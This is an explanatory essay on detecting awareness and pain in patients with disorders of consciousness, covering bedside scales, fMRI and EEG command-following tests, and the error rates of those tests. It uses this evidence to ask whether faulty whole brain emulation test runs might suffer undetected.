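# Detecting awareness and distress in minds that cannot communicate, and the lessons for brain emulation test runs

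## Unresponsive patients and emulation test runs

Disorders of consciousness, which include coma, the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state, follow brain injury and leave a person with few or no visible signs of awareness. Doctors diagnose them mainly by watching what a patient does, which works badly when the injury has also left the patient unable to move or speak. Over the past two decades, neurologists have found that some unresponsive patients can follow instructions in thought. When told to imagine a movement, these patients produce brain activity much like a healthy volunteer's but do not visibly respond. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026), an essay by a specialist in palliative care for neurological patients, reports that up to one in four patients diagnosed as vegetative may be able to do this. Pain is similarly hard to detect in infants and in patients who cannot speak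 for other reasons, because they cannot say whether they hurt.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings closely enough to do what that brain does. Nobody has built one of a human or mouse brain. The first attempts would contain errors, and a faulty emulation might, like some of these patients, be aware and perhaps in distress but unable to show it. The people running it would see strange output or none. They would have to work out whether it was suffering or only malfunctioning, meaning that its activity differed from the original brain's because of an error in the scan, the model or the software.

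The comparison between patients and emulations is limited in one important way, because a patient was aware before the injury and has the kind of brain that feels pain, while it is disputed whether software can feel anything. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg, a former computational neuroscientist, expects no agreement on this and "no easy way to prove it". Any question about detecting distress in an emulation therefore depends on an assumption. If an accurate emulation would feel what the brain felt, could anyone tell when a damaged one was suffering?

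### How an emulation would be made

In a 2014 paper quoted in Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), Sandberg summarizes brain emulation as scanning the structure of a particular brain and constructing a software model from the scan. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), is the fullest recent survey of the field and breaks the work down further.

1. Record the living brain. Electrodes or microscopes pick up when individual neurons fire, and in response to what.
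2. Reconstruct its wiring. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map of neurons and their connections (synapses) is a connectome. This step destroys the brain.
3. Model it. Each neuron becomes a set of equations, with adjustable values for such things as how strongly a synapse acts. Researchers tune those values until the model's activity matches the recordings.
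4. Run it, ideally in a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters for detecting distress because a simulation could complain convincingly of pain without any internal process resembling the brain's handling of pain.

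Errors can enter at every step. Electron microscopy, the usual way of imaging the slices, reveals very little about which transmitters a neuron uses or which receptors are at its synapses, both of which help determine how a connection behaves. Recordings cover only part of a brain, so modellers have to guess many values. Most models leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond. A model can match the recordings well and still have the wrong values, because different combinations of values can produce similar overall activity.

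Builders find such errors by running the model. A test run checks an emulation before anyone can rely on it to act or report. The builders compare its activity with recordings they did not use to build it, and its behaviour with the original's. Each mismatch points to something missing or wrong. Running defective versions is therefore the field's usual method, and a project to emulate a human brain this way would run a great many of them before one worked.

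Sandberg told Live Science that "early brain scans might be flawed, leading to brain-damaged emulations", and that their makers would owe them care. He told Gizmodo that emulations might have "existences not worth experiencing or be unable to express its wishes". An emulation with both problems would resemble the unresponsive patient.

Recent work on the fruit fly gives an idea of how an emulation can malfunction. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a fly's wiring into a network of 172,433 model neurons. The network steered a simulated body to nearly every source of odour without being tuned to do so. In tests without the body, however, an odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, neurons involved in learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. Faint input was enough to start this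 activity, which continued after the input ended. Most of the excess came from one class of synapse, which was far too strong when the team set its strength directly from the wiring. Cutting that strength to 15% reduced the response to a typical odour to about 7% of the cells. In a smaller error, one neuron type that quiets the Kenyon cells in the fly excited them in the model, because the method for inferring transmitters from the images had misidentified that type's transmitter.

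Minnick and colleagues could recognise the fault because physiologists had already measured the correct value in flies. No such single-cell measurement exists for most circuits of the human brain. Identifying a malfunction would also not settle whether it hurt. Runaway activity in circuits that produce pain could be a software error and still cause agony, if emulations can feel at all.

### Where emulation stands

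An online summary of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* sets minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, though a model that meets them can still be inaccurate. The model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, distinguish cell types, represent each neuron at least as a single firing unit, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

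Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, chiefly the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Mouse models cover single circuits or regions. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when it was first released. No one has recorded every neuron of any animal at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover roughly half of the worm's neurons and 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain.

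This matters when reading headlines about human-scale brain models. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of a human brain, on a Chinese supercomputer. They derived its wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows regions and the large tracts between them but no synapses. An earlier model, with as many neurons but about half the synapses, took its neuron densities from scans divided into three-millimetre cubes. Judging by the human sample above, each cube of cortex would hold more than 400,000 cells. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the team extrapolated that model's wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain. A scan that coarse cannot show which neuron connects to which, so the wiring was an educated guess rather than a copy of the researcher's. The "digital twin" that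 Stanford University announced in November 2026 is even further from an emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people.

Forecasts for brain emulation vary with the animal and with how much detail is required. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, calls a coarse-grained twin of the mouse brain feasible within five years. Schons thinks the first emulations of simple organisms such as flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and a human one probably within the next few decades. Schons also finds that no existing model has everything a viable emulation would need, including hormones and other modulatory systems and wiring that changes with activity. Because emulations are hypothetical, evidence about detecting awareness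 and distress has to come from unresponsive patients, who are numerous.

### Disorders of consciousness at the bedside

Neurologists distinguish wakefulness from awareness. Wakefulness is arousal, shown by open eyes and a cycle of sleep and waking. Awareness is having experiences. Patients in a coma show neither. Patients in the vegetative state, which many clinicians now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes, yawn, and may grimace or cry, but show no behavioural sign of awareness. Patients in the minimally conscious state show slight and inconsistent but clear signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes or sometimes obeying a command.

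The standard bedside instrument is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R). An examiner works through 23 items on six subscales (auditory, visual, motor, mouth and speech, communication, arousal), presenting sounds, objects, instructions and unpleasant stimuli and recording the responses. The items on each subscale range from reflexes to responses that require thought. One clear sign of awareness is enough to move a patient out of the vegetative category. *The influence of the CRS-R score on functional outcome* includes among these signs fixing the gaze on an object, following it, obeying a command and speaking intelligibly. A patient who communicates reliably or uses objects for their purpose has emerged from the minimally conscious state.

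Examiners base the diagnosis on the subscales rather than the total score, which runs from 0 to 23, because a patient with 7 to 9 points may fall in either category. In *Transcranial Random Noise Stimulation Does Not Improve Behavioral and Neurophysiological Measures*, a trial in vegetative patients, patients could score at most 2 points each for hearing, movement and speech, 1 for vision and 0 for communication.

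A single point can decide whether a patient is classed as vegetative or minimally conscious. *Differential brain activity in patients with disorders of consciousness* includes a table of scores in which two patients differ only on the motor subscale. The patient who scored 2, for pulling a limb away from a painful stimulus, is classed as vegetative, and the patient who scored 3, for reaching towards the place where it hurt, as minimally conscious. The same table lists at least two patients as vegetative with a visual score of 2, above the limit in the trial, so either someone made a mistake or clinicians differ in how they interpret a fixed gaze.

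Trained examiners mostly agree with one another. *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness* cites agreement statistics from 0.72 for the Chinese version of the scale to 0.99 for the Russian, where 1 is perfect agreement. These statistics only measure agreement about behaviour. Two examiners who see no response to a command will both record none, whether the patient is unaware, deaf, paralysed or asleep.

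Researchers can use brain recordings to detect responses that don't require movement. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In a command-following test, researchers ask the patient to perform a mental act and look for signs of it in one of these recordings. Patients who respond in the recording but not in their behaviour have cognitive motor dissociation.

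### Nociception, pain and distress

A limb that pulls away from a pinch shows nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli. Nociception can occur without felt pain, because a withdrawal reflex can run through the spinal cord alone. Pain is an experience, so it requires awareness. Distress, used here interchangeably with "suffering", means any experience that feels bad, including pain, fear and confusion.

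Doctors disagree about which parts of the brain are needed to feel pain. In 1994 a task force of American medical societies stated that patients in a persistent vegetative state lack the cortical capacity to be conscious of pain, and many clinicians still regard these patients' grimacing as a reflex produced by deeper brain structures. Hawkins contrasts this with the view of Jaak Panksepp and others that those deeper structures contribute to feeling itself. If they are right, a patient who grimaces might be feeling something unpleasant. The disagreement matters for emulation because a damaged emulation might have a working brainstem and a scrambled cortex, or the reverse.

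Hawkins also objects to measuring all suffering by pain. Patients who can feel fear or anxiety may suffer without any physical injury, and they lack the distractions that help other people cope. An emulation without a simulated body could be an extreme case. It would have no nociception in the usual sense, but it might still be frightened or confused. A test that measured only the response to a pinch would miss that fear or confusion.

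### How a test can be wrong

A marker is a measurable feature, such as a facial expression or an EEG pattern, that researchers take as evidence of awareness, pain or distress. Any marker can give false positives and false negatives. The invented figures below, for 200 unresponsive patients, show how to count both.

| | Aware | Not aware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Test negative | 10 | 152 | 162 |
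| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that test positive, here 8 of 160, or 5%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 95%.

How far to believe a given result also depends on how common awareness is in the group. In the table, 30 of the 38 patients who test positive (79%) are aware. If only 20 patients in 1,000 were aware, the same test would find 15 of them and wrongly flag 49 others, so fewer than a quarter of its positives would be right. Nobody knows what proportion of emulations would be aware.

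The table also assumes that somebody knows which 40 patients are aware. For unresponsive patients, researchers mostly lack ground truth, an independent way of knowing the right answer, so they use substitutes. They test healthy volunteers, who can confirm that they followed the instruction, though a method that works in an intact brain may fail in an injured one. They also analyse recordings made without any command. The share of these that the analysis calls positive is its false-call rate, which measures how often noise is classified as a response, but not whether the person was aware. Occasionally a patient recovers and researchers can ask her. Hawkins describes one who had failed an fMRI test and later reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

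There is no emulation equivalent of the healthy volunteer yet. Sandberg told Live Science that philosophically relevant evidence would start to arrive once people could ask a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain. Test runs come before that point, when the builders are still checking the emulation, including any answers it gives.

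## Asking for a mental act and looking for it in the brain

To find out whether a silent patient is aware, doctors usually start with a request, such as "squeeze my hand". A command-following test replaces the squeeze with a mental act, so a patient who cannot move can still comply.

### Tennis and the house

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported the case that started this line of research. Their patient was a 23-year-old woman diagnosed as vegetative after a traffic accident five months earlier. While she lay in an fMRI scanner, the team told her sometimes to imagine playing tennis and sometimes to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. Other groups have since used much the same procedure.

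1. The researchers explain both tasks and tell the patient to keep imagining until the cue to rest.
2. They alternate 30 seconds of imagery with rest, several times over. Blood oxygen rises only some seconds after neurons become active, so much shorter periods would blur into one another.
3. For each small cube of brain in the image, software tests whether the signal was higher during imagery than during rest. The researchers decide beforehand which regions count. For tennis it is the supplementary motor area, at the top of the brain, which helps to plan coordinated movements. For the house it is chiefly part of the parahippocampal gyrus, which is active when people find their way around, along with two regions further up, the posterior parietal and lateral premotor cortex.
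4. They apply a statistical threshold. Owen's team accepted only differences that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, a scan of 50,000 cubes containing nothing but noise would yield about 2,500 apparent responses.
5. They call the result positive if the expected region passes the threshold.

Owen's patient passed both tasks. *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2007) reports that her activity in all four regions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 12 healthy volunteers. Having two tasks made the result more convincing. Restlessness might increase a patient's brain activity whenever a voice spoke, but it would not explain movement planning after one instruction and navigation after the other.

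### Opening and closing a hand

Moving a critically ill patient to a scanner is risky, and some metal implants rule out scanning. Staff can bring EEG equipment to the bedside instead. According to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, the standard clinical arrangement of 21 electrodes is enough for the test, so intensive care staff can repeat it. The usual task is a hand movement, because moving a hand, trying to move it and imagining the movement all change the brain's rhythms over its motor areas.

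A case report, *Isolation Syndrome after Cardiac Arrest and Therapeutic Hypothermia*, describes one version of this test in detail. A recorded voice told the patient through headphones to keep opening and closing her right hand, and then to stop. Each run contained eight of these commands in alternation, and she did three runs over two days. Before each run, the researchers explained the task again and asked her to attempt the movement even if she could not make it.

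They analysed nine seconds of EEG after each command, starting one second after the voice finished. For each electrode they calculated the power spectrum, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency, and compared the spectra after "keep" and "stop". A positive result required, among other things, a significant difference at the same electrode in at least two runs. Video and muscle recordings from her forearm showed no hand movement, so a small twitch could not have caused any difference in the EEG.

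In a larger study published in 2019, Jan Claassen and colleagues at Columbia University used machine learning to make the comparison. They used similar commands for each hand and measured EEG power in four frequency bands. As Forgacs explains in a commentary on the study, they trained a separate classifier on each recording. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives each measurement a weight, adds up the weighted measurements, and labels the segment "keep" or "stop" depending on whether the total passes a cut-off. If it could reliably tell "keep" segments from "stop" segments using the EEG alone, they counted the patient as having responded.

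An fMRI analyst checks regions chosen in advance, whereas a classifier of this kind can use any consistent difference, at any electrode and in any of the bands. This helps with injured brains, whose responses may not look like a volunteer's, but a difference unrelated to obeying the command could also count as a response. In a statement from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, Claassen warned that artifacts can look like brain activation if researchers design the test poorly or apply the computation incorrectly.

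Some teams ask patients to imagine a movement, and others ask them to attempt it. Attempting is probably easier for an injured person because it does not require keeping up a mental picture. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) studied a man whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years. They asked him to try to move his left and right hands, with rests in between. His EEG changed when he was supposed to be trying, and the team concluded that he was following the commands.

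### How many patients respond

In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others published fMRI tests of 54 patients, 23 with a vegetative diagnosis and 31 minimally conscious. Five produced the right brain activity on request, including four from the vegetative group. Further bedside testing then found some sign of awareness in three of the five. Hawkins takes results like these as a warning against letting scans replace careful examination, since a better examination would have identified some of the same patients.

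Most of Monti's patients had been injured months or years before, but Claassen's were in intensive care, where families and doctors may be deciding whether to continue life support. His team tested 104 patients at one hospital, none of whom followed spoken commands. Sixteen of them, or 15%, showed a brain response to the motor commands, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The responses came a median of four days after the injury (George, 2019).

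The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled results for 353 adults tested at six centres in several countries between 2006 and 2023. Each person had a bedside CRS-R examination within seven days of an fMRI or EEG test, and about a third had both fMRI and EEG. The bedside examiners did not know the brain results. At the bedside, 241 people showed no response to commands, but 60 of them (25%) responded on fMRI, EEG or both. These 60 were younger than the rest (a median age of about 31, against 45) and more often had injuries from a blow to the head rather than from causes such as a stroke or cardiac arrest.

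One in four is the response rate for all 241 patients, though people often quote it as the rate for vegetative patients. The 241 included patients in the lower part of the minimally conscious state, who may follow an object with their eyes but do not obey commands or speak intelligibly. They made up 53% of the 60 who responded and 38% of those who did not. From those percentages, about 28 of roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state responded, or one in five. The bedside examination had already found signs of awareness in the other 32 or so who responded, and the scan or EEG showed that they also understood language and could act on it.

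The one-in-five figure is not a reliable estimate of the proportion among all such patients. Rates at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%, which Bodien and colleagues attribute partly to differences in recruitment, tasks and analysis. They also used a convenience sample, made up of whichever patients were available, and the long-term patients in it had all survived and had access to a research hospital. Families who suspect that a relative is aware have more reason to seek out such a hospital.

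Newer equipment has given similar numbers. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy uses a cap, worn in bed, that shines light through the skull and measures how much of it the blood absorbs. It detects the same kind of oxygen changes as fMRI. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* (Kazazian, Kolisnyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 8 of 32 intensive care patients responded when told to imagine tennis, and a larger study of long-term patients in which 7 of 50 responded despite having shown no awareness in their behaviour.

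### From following a command to being aware

None of these instruments records awareness itself. Researchers infer it, and the inference has three premises:

1. The recording contains a real response to the instruction, not noise or an artifact.
2. The patient produced that response by understanding the instruction and performing the mental act.
3. Anyone who understands and carries out such an instruction is aware at the time.

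Telling whether a response is real depends on the statistics and on precautions such as the muscle recordings. The quality of results varies a good deal. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) applied ten published EEG analyses to recordings made without any command. Three of them falsely classified 14% to 23% of patients as positive, and the other seven did so for 7% or fewer.

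Even a real response might not be deliberate. Among Owen's first critics, Nachev and Husain, and separately Greenberg, suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the patient's brain activity automatically. The brain reacts to familiar words without any effort from the listener, and some of that reaction can occur without awareness.

Owen and colleagues replied that automatic reactions to words last a few seconds and appear in areas that process words. Their patient's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until she heard the cue to rest, and it appeared in areas for planning movement and navigation. They also ran the experiment Greenberg had proposed, scanning a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything. They analysed the scan the same way as the patient's and found no sustained activity in any of those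 regions.

A single volunteer is weak evidence, especially since an injured brain might react to words in ways that a healthy one does not. Owen and colleagues nevertheless called the responses "impossible to explain" as automatic, which claims more than they had shown. Nachev and Husain wanted proof that such activity never occurs without the corresponding mental act. Owen and colleagues correctly objected that this would take an infinite number of experiments. A more reasonable demand is a test in which the words cannot account for the pattern of activity.

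In Monti's study, researchers asked a patient simple questions about his family and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. The cue to respond was the same neutral word, "answer", after every question, so it could not have determined which brain region became active. For five of the six questions, his brain activity matched the correct answer. For the sixth, he showed no activity in either set of regions. Someone picking answers at random would get five out of five right about once in 32 attempts.

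In the EEG tests, "keep opening and closing your hand" and "stop opening and closing your hand" name the same movement, so a difference in the EEG is less likely to come from just hearing the movement named. It could still come from something less specific than imagining the movement. Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected the statistics of one EEG method and found that it separated imagery from rest in 93% of sessions with stroke patients, but rarely separated imagery of the left hand from imagery of the right. They suggest that such tests may detect engagement with the task rather than the imagined movement. Detecting engagement could still be evidence of awareness, since engaging with a task and disengaging from it on request is also a way of following instructions.

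The remaining step is to infer that a patient who follows an instruction is aware. Kazazian and colleagues treat this as a matter of definition, because a positive result needs the patient's active participation, which is missing if the patient lacks awareness. Absence seizures, a form of epileptic seizure, may be a counterexample. During one, a person stops what they are doing and stares blankly, usually for some seconds, and often remembers nothing of it afterwards. Some people still follow simple commands in this state. If they do so without being aware, following a command does not prove awareness.

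Bayne, Seth and colleagues give two replies in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. First, it is unclear whether these people are fully unconscious during the seizure. Second, they seem to perform only overlearned movements on command, such as walking or clenching a fist, which is arguably different from producing mental imagery on request.

The second reply works better for fMRI than for EEG. Nobody has an overlearned habit of imagining a walk through their own house on cue, but opening and closing a hand is not very far from clenching a fist. However, the EEG test requires patients to start and stop as told, repeatedly, for several minutes, which is much longer than a typical absence seizure. An automatic reaction might account for one squeeze of the hand, but it is a poor explanation of such sustained responses. In a statement from Mass General Brigham, Bodien's team conclude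 that patients who manage the task can understand language, remember instructions and sustain attention.

Doctors also accept the same premise every day without a scanner, when they count a deliberate squeeze of the hand as a sign of awareness. They would need a reason not to count an equally deliberate act of imagination.

Wang, Xue and Di (2026), in *From detection to decision*, argue that cognitive motor dissociation is not direct evidence of subjective experience and shows only that a lack of behaviour does not mean a lack of consciousness. They are right that the evidence is indirect. But so is the evidence from bedside behaviour, as they acknowledge, and in principle so is the evidence that any other person is conscious. For a human patient with a clear, repeated response, awareness is by far the best explanation.

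The third premise needs the word "human" because it generalises from people who can follow instructions of this kind and who are, as far as anyone can tell, aware when they do it. Bayne and colleagues point out that command following might be a highly specific sign of awareness in humans but a poor one in certain AI systems. Whether it would be as good a sign in an emulation as in humans depends on whether the emulation reproduces whatever in the brain links following instructions with being aware.

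### Asking whether it hurts

Bayne and colleagues use the term content validity for a test's ability to reveal what someone is experiencing, such as pain, as well as whether they are experiencing anything. Command-following tests have very little of it. A positive result shows that the patient was imagining tennis, or trying to move a hand, and was therefore aware. Someone still has to ask the patient what they are feeling, because the result would be the same whether they were comfortable, bored, terrified or in severe pain, as long as the pain or fear left them enough attention for the task.

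The answering code from Monti's study makes this possible. The best-known attempt involved Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had believed to be vegetative for more than a decade. His parents were convinced that he was communicating with them. According to Maclean's, Owen, by then at the University of Western Ontario, first scanned him in February 2012. East Idaho News' *Man in Supposed Vegetative State Communicates* reports that Routley was to imagine walking through his home for "yes" and playing tennis for "no". Owen began with questions whose answers he already knew, such as whether the sky was blue and whether it was yellow. Routley also identified his name, his carer's name and the date.

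That June, with a BBC crew filming, Owen asked Scott Routley whether he was in pain. The scan showed the brain activity associated with imagining tennis, which meant no. The BBC's *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'* called this the first time that an uncommunicative patient with a severe brain injury had given an answer relevant to his care.

The questions with known answers showed that Routley could use the code, but nobody could check his answer about pain in the same way. The code was more reliable because "no" required him to do something. In some studies, patients imagine a movement for "yes" and rest for "no", so a patient who has fallen asleep or stopped following appears to be answering "no". When the question is about pain, a false "no" is the more dangerous error. Owen was still wary of the result and told the reporter that "the stakes are quite high".

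His answer also covered only physical pain on the day of the scan. It did not rule out pain at other times, fear or loneliness, each of which would have needed a separate question.

The programme also caused an argument about diagnosis. An editorial in the medical journal *BMJ* criticised it for not clearly distinguishing vegetative from minimally conscious patients. In *Panorama responds to editorial on fMRI for vegetative and minimally conscious states*, Walsh, Simmonds and colleagues, a group made up of the programme-makers, Owen and a neurologist, replied that the script had explained the difference several times. The dispute affects how surprising the case was, but it has little bearing on whether Routley's answer was genuine, because a minimally conscious patient who cannot speak or gesture would have needed the scanner just as much.

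Owen's group later tried a method meant to be more natural for patients, described in Relias Media's *Sometimes Coma Is Not a Coma*. People in the scanner heard a question such as "Is your name Steven?", then a voice repeating "yes" in some 22-second blocks and "no" in others, mixed with spoken numbers. They answered by paying attention to the word they meant, so they did not have to remember which imagined activity stood for which answer.

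Communication of this kind has seldom worked. Only one of Monti's 54 patients answered questions through the scanner. Kazazian and colleagues list two attempts with near-infrared light, in which patients rested to answer "no". In one, researchers asked five minimally conscious patients five questions each, and one patient answered all five consistently. If all five patients had answered at random, there would still have been about a 15% chance of at least one getting every question right. The other attempt tested 19 patients, and one of the ten in a vegetative state responded consistently.

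Even the successes are modest by the bedside standard. Aubinet, Gillet and Regnier (2025), in *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*, explain that a patient must answer all six simple questions correctly, such as "Am I clapping my hand right now?", for their communication to be rated functional on the CRS-R. Monti's patient, with five correct answers and one blank, would not have met this standard. It is hard to meet, since people who have clearly regained consciousness after a head injury sometimes fail such questions too. Answering in code is harder still, because the patient has to keep the question, the answer and the code in mind at once.

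Hawkins expects that only a small subset of patients will ever be able to make medical decisions this way, because they tire quickly, their attention comes and goes, and they can usually answer only yes-or-no questions.

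## How often command-following tests are wrong

Command-following tests miss many people who can follow commands, and they sometimes detect a response when nobody gave a command. Researchers can't confirm whether an unresponsive patient is following commands, so they estimate both error rates from other people: patients who visibly follow commands, healthy volunteers, and patients who had an EEG for other reasons and heard no commands.

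### Missed cases

Bodien and colleagues, whose pooled study produced the one-in-four figure, also tested 112 patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 of them (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG, so the tests missed the other 69.

Of these 112 patients, 35 had emerged from the minimally conscious state and so were clearly aware, yet the tests missed 18 of them. The response rate was lowest after cardiac arrest or another loss of oxygen, at 1 patient in 12, compared with 30 of 68 after a head injury.

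Among patients who had both fMRI and EEG tests, 58% responded on at least one, compared with 31% of those who had only fMRI and 22% of those who had only EEG. Some of that difference may not reflect better detection, because a second test adds another chance of a false positive, and centres may have managed to do both tests mainly in patients who were doing better.

Some healthy people also fail command-following tests. Before testing patients, the centres tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, and 70% to 100% of each group responded.

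Bodien and colleagues offer several explanations for the misses. The scanner and EEG tasks require a patient to remember an instruction and act on it for minutes, whereas a bedside test requires one movement. The centres also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, which makes false negatives more likely. Patients also fluctuate. Wang and colleagues note that some show signs of awareness at one time of day and none at another, so a test can miss them because of when it is run.

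Gorenshtein and colleagues found a similar problem in people whose awareness was not in question. They applied a published EEG analysis to recordings of 47 awake patients with recent strokes who had been asked to imagine moving a hand. The analysis classified only 9 of them (19%) as responding. Nobody had checked that all 47 were doing the task, so some of the other 38 may not have tried.

At least one patient who failed an fMRI test, the woman described by Hawkins, later said she had tried to follow the command. She was one of three people who showed no sign of following it in a study that Jonathan Bardin and colleagues published in 2011. Her account depends on her memory of a time when her brain was still recovering, and few patients have given researchers similar accounts. Still, it is direct evidence that someone can understand the instruction, try to carry it out and fail the test.

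Because the tests miss so many patients who can follow commands, a negative result is only weak evidence that a patient cannot. Suppose half the patients in a group can follow commands, and a test detects 38% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A negative result would lower a patient's chance of being able to follow commands only from 50% to about 40%.

### Poor agreement between fMRI and EEG

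If fMRI and EEG both detected command following well, they would usually pick out the same patients. Bodien and colleagues could check this in the 122 people who had both tests, and they found almost no agreement beyond chance. Their measure was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two tests always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than two unrelated tests would. It corrects for chance because two tests that are usually negative will agree most of the time even if neither works. Two unrelated tests that each come out positive for 300 of 1,000 patients would both be positive for about 90 and both negative for about 490, so they would agree on about 580. If two tests with the same positive rate agreed on 590 patients, kappa would be (590 − 580) ÷ (1,000 − 580), or about 0.02.

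Bodien and colleagues found that the tests agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.02 to 0.04 between fMRI and EEG, and 0.09 to 0.15 between the bedside examination and either brain test.

Misses alone would not necessarily make kappa so low. If half of those 1,000 patients could follow commands, and each test detected a random 30% of them with no false positives, kappa would be about 0.18. A value near zero suggests a further explanation. Bodien and colleagues consider it possible that the patients' awareness changed between the two tests, or that fMRI and EEG pick up different abilities. Many of the positives may also have been false. Or perhaps nearly everyone tested could follow commands and each test missed people at random, so that the two agreed only by chance. Kappa therefore cannot be used to tell whether almost everyone in a group is aware or almost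 nobody is.

EEG and fMRI seldom confirm each other's positive results. Counting a patient as positive if either test is positive finds more people, but it also includes the false positives of both. So the false positive rate matters a great deal, and researchers have argued about it since 2011.

### Three disputed patients

In 2011 Damian Cruse and others reported in *The Lancet* that 3 of 16 vegetative patients had followed commands on EEG. At the start of each block of trials, a voice told the patient to imagine moving either the right hand or the toes whenever a tone sounded, and 15 tones followed. The team then trained a classifier to tell hand trials from toe trials.

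Each trial gave the classifier 30,000 measurements (25 electrodes, four frequency bands and 300 time points), but no patient had more than 202 usable trials. With so few trials, some combination of measurements will always separate hand from toes in the data used for training. Cruse's team therefore trained the classifier on all the blocks except one hand block and the neighbouring toe block, tested it on those two, and repeated this until every block had been tested. They then calculated how likely it was that guessing would get as many trials right.

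Cruse's team gave their data and software to a group at Weill Cornell Medical College and the University of Liège, who reached a different conclusion. In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013), Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues objected that the original calculation treated every trial as a separate piece of evidence. The patients' recordings contained a lot of electrical activity from muscles, which varied from block to block, so trials in the same block resembled one another regardless of what, if anything, the patient was imagining.

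The *Webappendix* to their reanalysis explains the consequence with coins. If you flip a penny 100 times, you will get more than 60 heads about 2% of the time. If you flip a ten-cent coin ten times and count each flip as ten, you will get more than 60 "heads" about 17% of the time. Anyone who mistook those ten flips for 100 separate ones would think the result much rarer than it is.

Two findings suggested that this had happened. Across the 16 patients, the classifier scored far below chance more often than it should have, which dependent trials would explain but real hand and toe imagery would not. In two of the three positive patients, its accuracy also fell to chance or below when the hand and toe blocks used for testing were further apart in time.

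Goldfine and colleagues then repeated the analysis without those assumptions. They tested the classifier on every possible pair of hand and toe blocks. They judged the result by shuffling the labels of whole blocks and counting how often the classifier did as well on the shuffled data as on the real data.

| Patient | Original accuracy | Original p-value | p-value after reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
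| 1 | 61% | 0.0015 | 0.093 |
| 12 | 71% | 0.0000003 | 0.065 |
| 13 | 78% | 0.00000003 | 0.029 |

A p-value here is the probability of doing at least this well by chance. Only patient 13's p-value remained below the usual threshold of 0.05. But when 16 patients are tested at that threshold, there is a 56% chance that at least one will pass by luck. After the team corrected for this, no patient passed.

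That doesn't prove that the three patients were doing nothing. Patient 13 completed only four pairs of blocks, which can be shuffled in only 35 ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.029. Some healthy people also failed the stricter analysis. Goldfine and colleagues had data from five volunteers, chosen to cover the range from good to poor performers. Three had passed the original test, and only two of those still had significant results after the correction.

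A simpler comparison gave stronger evidence against the original claim about the patients. Goldfine and colleagues compared the EEG just before the tone with the EEG after it, testing each frequency and electrode separately, and found a difference in all five volunteers but in none of the 16 patients. The claim may still have been right about at least one patient, but the evidence for it was much weaker than the original p-values implied.

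The volunteers' recordings mostly met the assumptions that the patients' recordings violated. A method can therefore work in every healthy person tested and still give misleading results in the patients it is meant for.

### Running the analyses where nobody gave a command

One way to find out how often these tests are wrong is to run their analyses on patients' recordings that contain no real response. *Covert Consciousness* (2026), by Young, Nagel, Mudrik and colleagues, proposed this as a "ghost response check". Gorenshtein and colleagues ran it on ten command-following analyses published between 2011 and 2026.

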